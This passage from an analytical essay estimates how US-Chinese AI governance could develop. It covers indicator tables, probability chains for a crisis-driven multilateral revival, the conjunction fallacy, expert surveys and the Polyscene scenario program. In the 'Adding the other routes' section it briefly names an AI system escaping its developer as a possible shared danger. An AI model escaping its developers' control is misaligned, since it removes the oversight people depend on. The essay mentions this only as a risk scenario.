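That is well below the 83 percent in the two-path version, and the probability of the condominium has risen from 10 percent to 30 percent. Inspection makes the bipolar path unlikely but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so accession has its own row in the table.

| Outcome | Sign that would point to it | How the pair could mislead |
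|---|---|---|
| Managed competition | The truce and AI talks last three years without a near-catastrophe or a wider agreement | It looks like the start of a revival |
| Two-power condominium | A binding US-Chinese deal gives other states duties but no vote | It looks like a successful revival |
| Rules made by middle powers | Twenty states adopt binding AI rules without Washington or Beijing | Rivalry between the two powers hides it |
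| Dominance by one country | Developers in one country stay more than a year ahead of all foreign rivals for two years | It looks bipolar, because the leader sees no need to cooperate |
| War | Fighting between American and Chinese forces kills more than 1,000 people | It looks at first like the crisis that will bring a revival |

The dominance row adapts the Centre for Future Generations' definition of a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. It includes the two-year condition because one impressive model can open a gap that closes within months.

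Some events do not fit any of these outcomes neatly. KJZZ reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to continue talks on reducing nuclear risks. If those talks led to limits on AI in nuclear command, three powers would have agreed on them without giving any other country a say. Trump also said that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, many countries would lose the choice between American and Chinese technology that defines a bipolar order. They might turn to China or try harder to build their own systems.

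Missing evidence can mislead too. In 1998 American intelligence saw no sign that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, shortly before it did. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations that India had good reason to hide. The US and China could also make progress in secret, just as a secret concession helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. The lack of an announcement about the November round of the AI dialogue is therefore only mild evidence that the talks have stalled. Inspectors and new treaty members are much harder to hide, so if neither has appeared by the end of 2030, their absence should count for more.

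## How likely is each path?

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it less probable, but often makes it seem more probable, because the details explain one another. The prediction that Washington and Beijing will agree on AI rules that other states join sounds naive on its own, but almost natural if the scenario includes a missile crisis beforehand.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this effect on professionals in July 1982 and published the results in 1983. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts at companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Everyone used the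 same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because whenever both happen, the suspension happens. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates, a kind of average that gives less weight to a few very high answers, was 0.47 percent for the two events together and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They thought people find it more natural to ask how likely a suspension would be if the Soviets invaded, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both events happening.

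Each forecaster in Istanbul answered only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland, which was under martial law that summer, may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked. But people also make the mistake when they see both statements side by side. Of 115 undergraduates, 58 percent thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

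Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's reply that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. That is a good reason to estimate the likelihood of Multilateral Resurgence by counting imaginary futures.

### The crisis path as a chain

Imagine 1,000 versions of the ten years to the end of 2036, with invented but not unreasonable numbers. In 300 of them the United States and China have a crisis as grave as the Cuban missile crisis. They survive it without a war in 240. Both governments then step back in 96, and in 29 of those the step back leads to rules that other states join and help to shape. As probabilities,

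0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.029,

or about 3 percent. No single step looks hopeless, which is why the story is more convincing than the result.

The Cold War offers a rough check on the first number. It lasted a little over 40 years and produced one crisis that nearly everyone puts in this class, a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, or 22 percent over a decade. Counting a second crisis, such as Berlin in 1961, raises the ten-year figure to about 40 percent. Washington and Beijing may be more or less careful than Washington and Moscow were.

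Estimates of the likelihood of smaller crises are much higher. In the Council on Foreign Relations' conflict risk assessment for 2026, experts put the chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan that year at 50 percent. At that rate almost every decade would contain one, but such a crisis might not involve American forces, let alone make the US and Chinese governments fear nuclear war. The evidence for the other three numbers is even thinner, since nobody has established how often rivals cooperate after a near-catastrophe.

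The table therefore varies the inputs. The last column is the chance of a crisis that turns into a war.

| Assumptions | Crisis | No war | Step back | Becomes multilateral | Whole path | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9% | 6% |
| Crises twice as likely | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.8% | 12% |
| More dangerous crises | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.2% | 12% |
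| The two powers keep the deal to themselves | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 6% |
| All four steps favourable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13.5% | 5% |
| All four steps unfavourable | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 4% |

Even with generous values at every step, the path has less than a one-in-seven chance. Each step would need a probability of about 0.84 for the path to be as likely as not. A worse scare isn't obviously better for cooperation. In the row on more dangerous crises, leaders are more willing to step back, but fewer pairs of leaders get the opportunity, so the chance of a revival barely changes while the chance of war doubles.

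### Adding the other routes

In 700 of the 1,000 futures there is no such crisis, but cooperation can still come about in several ways. Ordinary bargaining might produce a binding US-Chinese agreement in 105 of them, and other states might join it with a real say in 32 of those. A shared danger, such as an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes its developer, might lead to common rules in another 35. In 21 more, middle powers might write rules that Washington and Beijing later adopt. On these assumptions, the three routes account for 88 futures, three times as many as the crisis path, and a multilateral order of some kind emerges in about 12 percent of all futures.

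That is lower than the 20 percent in the earlier examples of how indicators change a forecast, but both figures are invented. Someone who thought ordinary bargaining twice as promising would get about 15 percent. The comparison between the routes is more useful than these figures. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by scenarios tend to rate an outcome with one sequence of likely steps as more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many ways, each unlikely. Readers of the 2021 report could therefore overrate the crisis path and underrate cooperation in general.

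The same method works for Bipolar World. Suppose that most third countries have to choose a technology bloc in 500 of the 1,000 futures, that the United States also imposes broad secondary sanctions in 250 of those, and that all US-Chinese cooperation ends in 50 of those. The full scenario then has a 5 percent chance, close to the 3 percent for the other scenario.

A looser description of Bipolar World, in which the United States and China lead separate chip industries, pressure their partners and make only narrow deals, would fit several hundred of the futures, but it would also overlap heavily with managed competition. Whether Bipolar World is more likely than Multilateral Resurgence therefore depends on how much of each scenario has to come true. Both are unlikely to happen exactly as written. If only the general direction has to match, continued rivalry is much more likely than a multilateral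 revival.

### What experts expect

Two recent surveys address much of this question. From April 30 to June 16, 2026, Brandt and Segal surveyed mainly members of CFR and of a network of foreign-policy institutes, and only 237 of the 362 respondents answered every section. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) presents the Atlantic Council's latest annual survey of strategists and foresight practitioners, which had 447 respondents from 72 countries. That survey ran from November 14 to December 5, 2025, before Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face and the three Trump-Xi meetings of 2026. Of its respondents, 231 were American citizens and one was Chinese (Atlantic Council, *Global Foresight 2036*, 2026).

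| Survey | Question | Answer | Difference from the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Segal | How coherent will AI governance be in 2035, from 0 to 100? | Mean of 32 | It measures a degree of coherence, not a probability |
| Brandt and Segal | What would a US-Chinese conflict do to governance? | 53 percent expected fragmentation | It combines war with a crisis that both powers survive |
| Brandt and Segal | How many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035? | 46 percent expected two or three, 54 percent expected dozens | Two American companies would count as two actors |
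| Aylward and colleagues | Who will dominate the world in 2036? | 7 percent said the United States, 4 percent China, and about nine in ten expected a bipolar or multipolar world | It leaves open whether the leading powers cooperate |
| Aylward and colleagues | Will there be another world war within ten years? | More than 40 percent said yes | It counts people and does not give a probability |
| Aylward and colleagues | Where will international cooperation grow most? | 20 percent said technology governance | It ranks fields, and even the fastest growth could be small |

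The wording in the second row matters most for the crisis path. CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asked about "Military conflict or acute crisis between the U.S. and China". Some respondents may have imagined a war over Taiwan and others a brief crisis that ended peacefully. Multilateral Resurgence depends on which kind of crisis occurs, so the 53 percent is weaker evidence against the scenario than it first appears. It does show that more than half of these experts did not expect a confrontation to bring governments together.

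The 40 percent in the fifth row is the share of experts who said yes to a world war, not the probability they gave it. If all respondents answered according to which outcome they thought more likely, the share saying yes would be zero if they all put the chance of war at 45 percent, and 100 percent if they all put it at 55 percent. Experts give actual probabilities less often, but *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) cites one from the historian Philip Zelikow, who in 2024 put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 percent.

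The survey is more useful for showing where respondents see danger. Among those who expected a world war, 43 percent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, or at least 17 percent of the whole sample. Seventy percent of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50 percent two years before. Seventy-one percent expected the United Nations to lose influence, and 65 percent expected the same of the WTO. If they are right, a multilateral revival would have to rebuild those bodies or work around them.

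Respondents don't seem to treat a bipolar and a multipolar world as alternatives. In the previous survey, of 357 people in late 2024, 47 percent expected a world largely divided into China-aligned and US-aligned blocs and three-quarters expected a multipolar one, so at least a fifth must have expected both. They may have meant two military blocs in a world with several economic centres, which is a reasonable view but differs from the forced choice in Bipolar World.

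Of the respondents who expected both two blocs and a formal alliance of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, 62 percent predicted a world war, compared with 33 percent of everyone else. Pessimistic respondents might expect every bad outcome, so this doesn't show that blocs cause wars.

Some answers changed so fast that they reflect little besides the news. The share expecting no use of nuclear weapons within a decade rose from 52 to 78 percent in one year. The share naming climate change as the field where cooperation would grow most fell from 49 to 19 percent in two years. Fifty-eight percent thought China would be the leading economic power by 2036, but two specialists at the Atlantic Council, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, responded that at 2025 growth rates China's economy would not overtake America's until 2041.

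A better question would have a fixed date, a checkable outcome and a condition. For example, if American and Chinese forces exchange fire before 2031 but avoid a war, will both governments accept a verifiable limit on AI within the following 12 months? The answers would give an estimate for the third step of the chain. Nobody could score them unless the crisis happened, but they would show whether people who find the scenario plausible believe its central claim.

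### Scenarios as forecasts

Scenario exercises can make the conjunction problem worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through detailed scenarios often raised their estimates for the outcomes in them, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. Someone who reads four good but incompatible stories about the US-Chinese rivalry, one at a time, might give each a 40 percent chance without noticing that the total is 160 percent.

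Scenario writers reply that they aren't forecasting. Engelke and colleagues say so explicitly and describe their aim as understanding how today's choices could lead to better or worse worlds. Even an unlikely scenario can be valuable, because it can help people prepare. The usual example of success is Shell. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) recount in *Polyscene* that the company's planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that included restrictions on oil supply, so its leaders had already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo came.

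That is a good but limited defence of writing Multilateral Resurgence. A government can't prepare equally for every future, so it needs some idea of their probabilities to decide how much to spend on each. The evidence that scenarios improve thinking is also weaker than Shell's reputation suggests. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision. Shell is famous partly because the disruption it prepared for happened, and companies that prepared carefully for the wrong future are less likely to become textbook cases.

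Polyscene is a program that tries to generate scenarios without human writers. It starts from data on how countries stand with one another and finds every combination of wars that a plausible chain of events could produce. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the situation on January 1, 2021 for China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and allowed up to five events. Across the eight scenarios it produced, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs did fight by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not, nor did Russia and the United States. None of the other ten pairs went to war.

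Five pairs picked at random would include all three actual wars only about 2 percent of the time, but random picking is a poor standard of comparison. In the starting data, Iran was already hostile to Israel and the United States, and Russia and Ukraine were already imposing sanctions on each other, so an attentive newspaper reader might have made much the same list. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the program already knowing what had happened, and they call the comparison an illustration, not a standalone test.

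The details are less accurate than the outcomes. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In reality, Iran supplied drones to Russia. The program got the war right but the events leading to it wrong, as detailed scenarios usually do. This is another reason to give more weight to a scenario's outcome than to its plot.

Polyscene also can't provide the probabilities missing from the 2021 report. It doesn't rank its scenarios, and it discards any story that ends without a war, because each scenario has to challenge the conventional expectation, which was peace. None of the eight scenarios puts China at war, but Abdelwahed and colleagues say a longer chain of events could. The outcomes record only who is fighting whom, so neither a technology bloc nor a treaty could appear among them.

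### Planning on a near-catastrophe

Delaying serious diplomacy until a crisis has frightened both governments would risk a catastrophic war, though an official who found Multilateral Resurgence convincing might conclude that the delay is necessary. With the chain's starting values, 60 futures include a war for every 29 that include a revival after a crisis. More frequent crises would not improve that ratio, because they would increase both numbers in the same proportion.

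The defence of preparing for a crisis is that governments can draft agreements and test monitoring equipment in advance without wanting a crisis or waiting for one, which is very different from letting the danger grow.

| Policy | Crisis | Step back | Revival through a crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.9% | 6% |
| Let tension grow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 4.3% | 9% |
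| Prepare agreements | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.3% | 6% |

Preparation and letting tension grow each add 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a revival through a crisis, but letting tension grow also adds three points to the chance of war. Preparation that included working hotlines might also lower the chance of war, because fewer misunderstandings would become crises.

Preparation could backfire if leaders who trust the safety measures take more risks, as some Chinese strategists fear would happen with American ships and aircraft. A draft written for one kind of crisis may also suit another badly. An agreement on human control of weapons, for instance, would be little help after a cyberattack by agents that no government had launched. These are reasons to prepare several modest texts instead of one grand treaty, and to keep promises of restraint separate from permission to operate closer to the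 other side. Negotiators could also sign the same drafts in the 700 futures without a grave crisis, whenever both governments saw an advantage.
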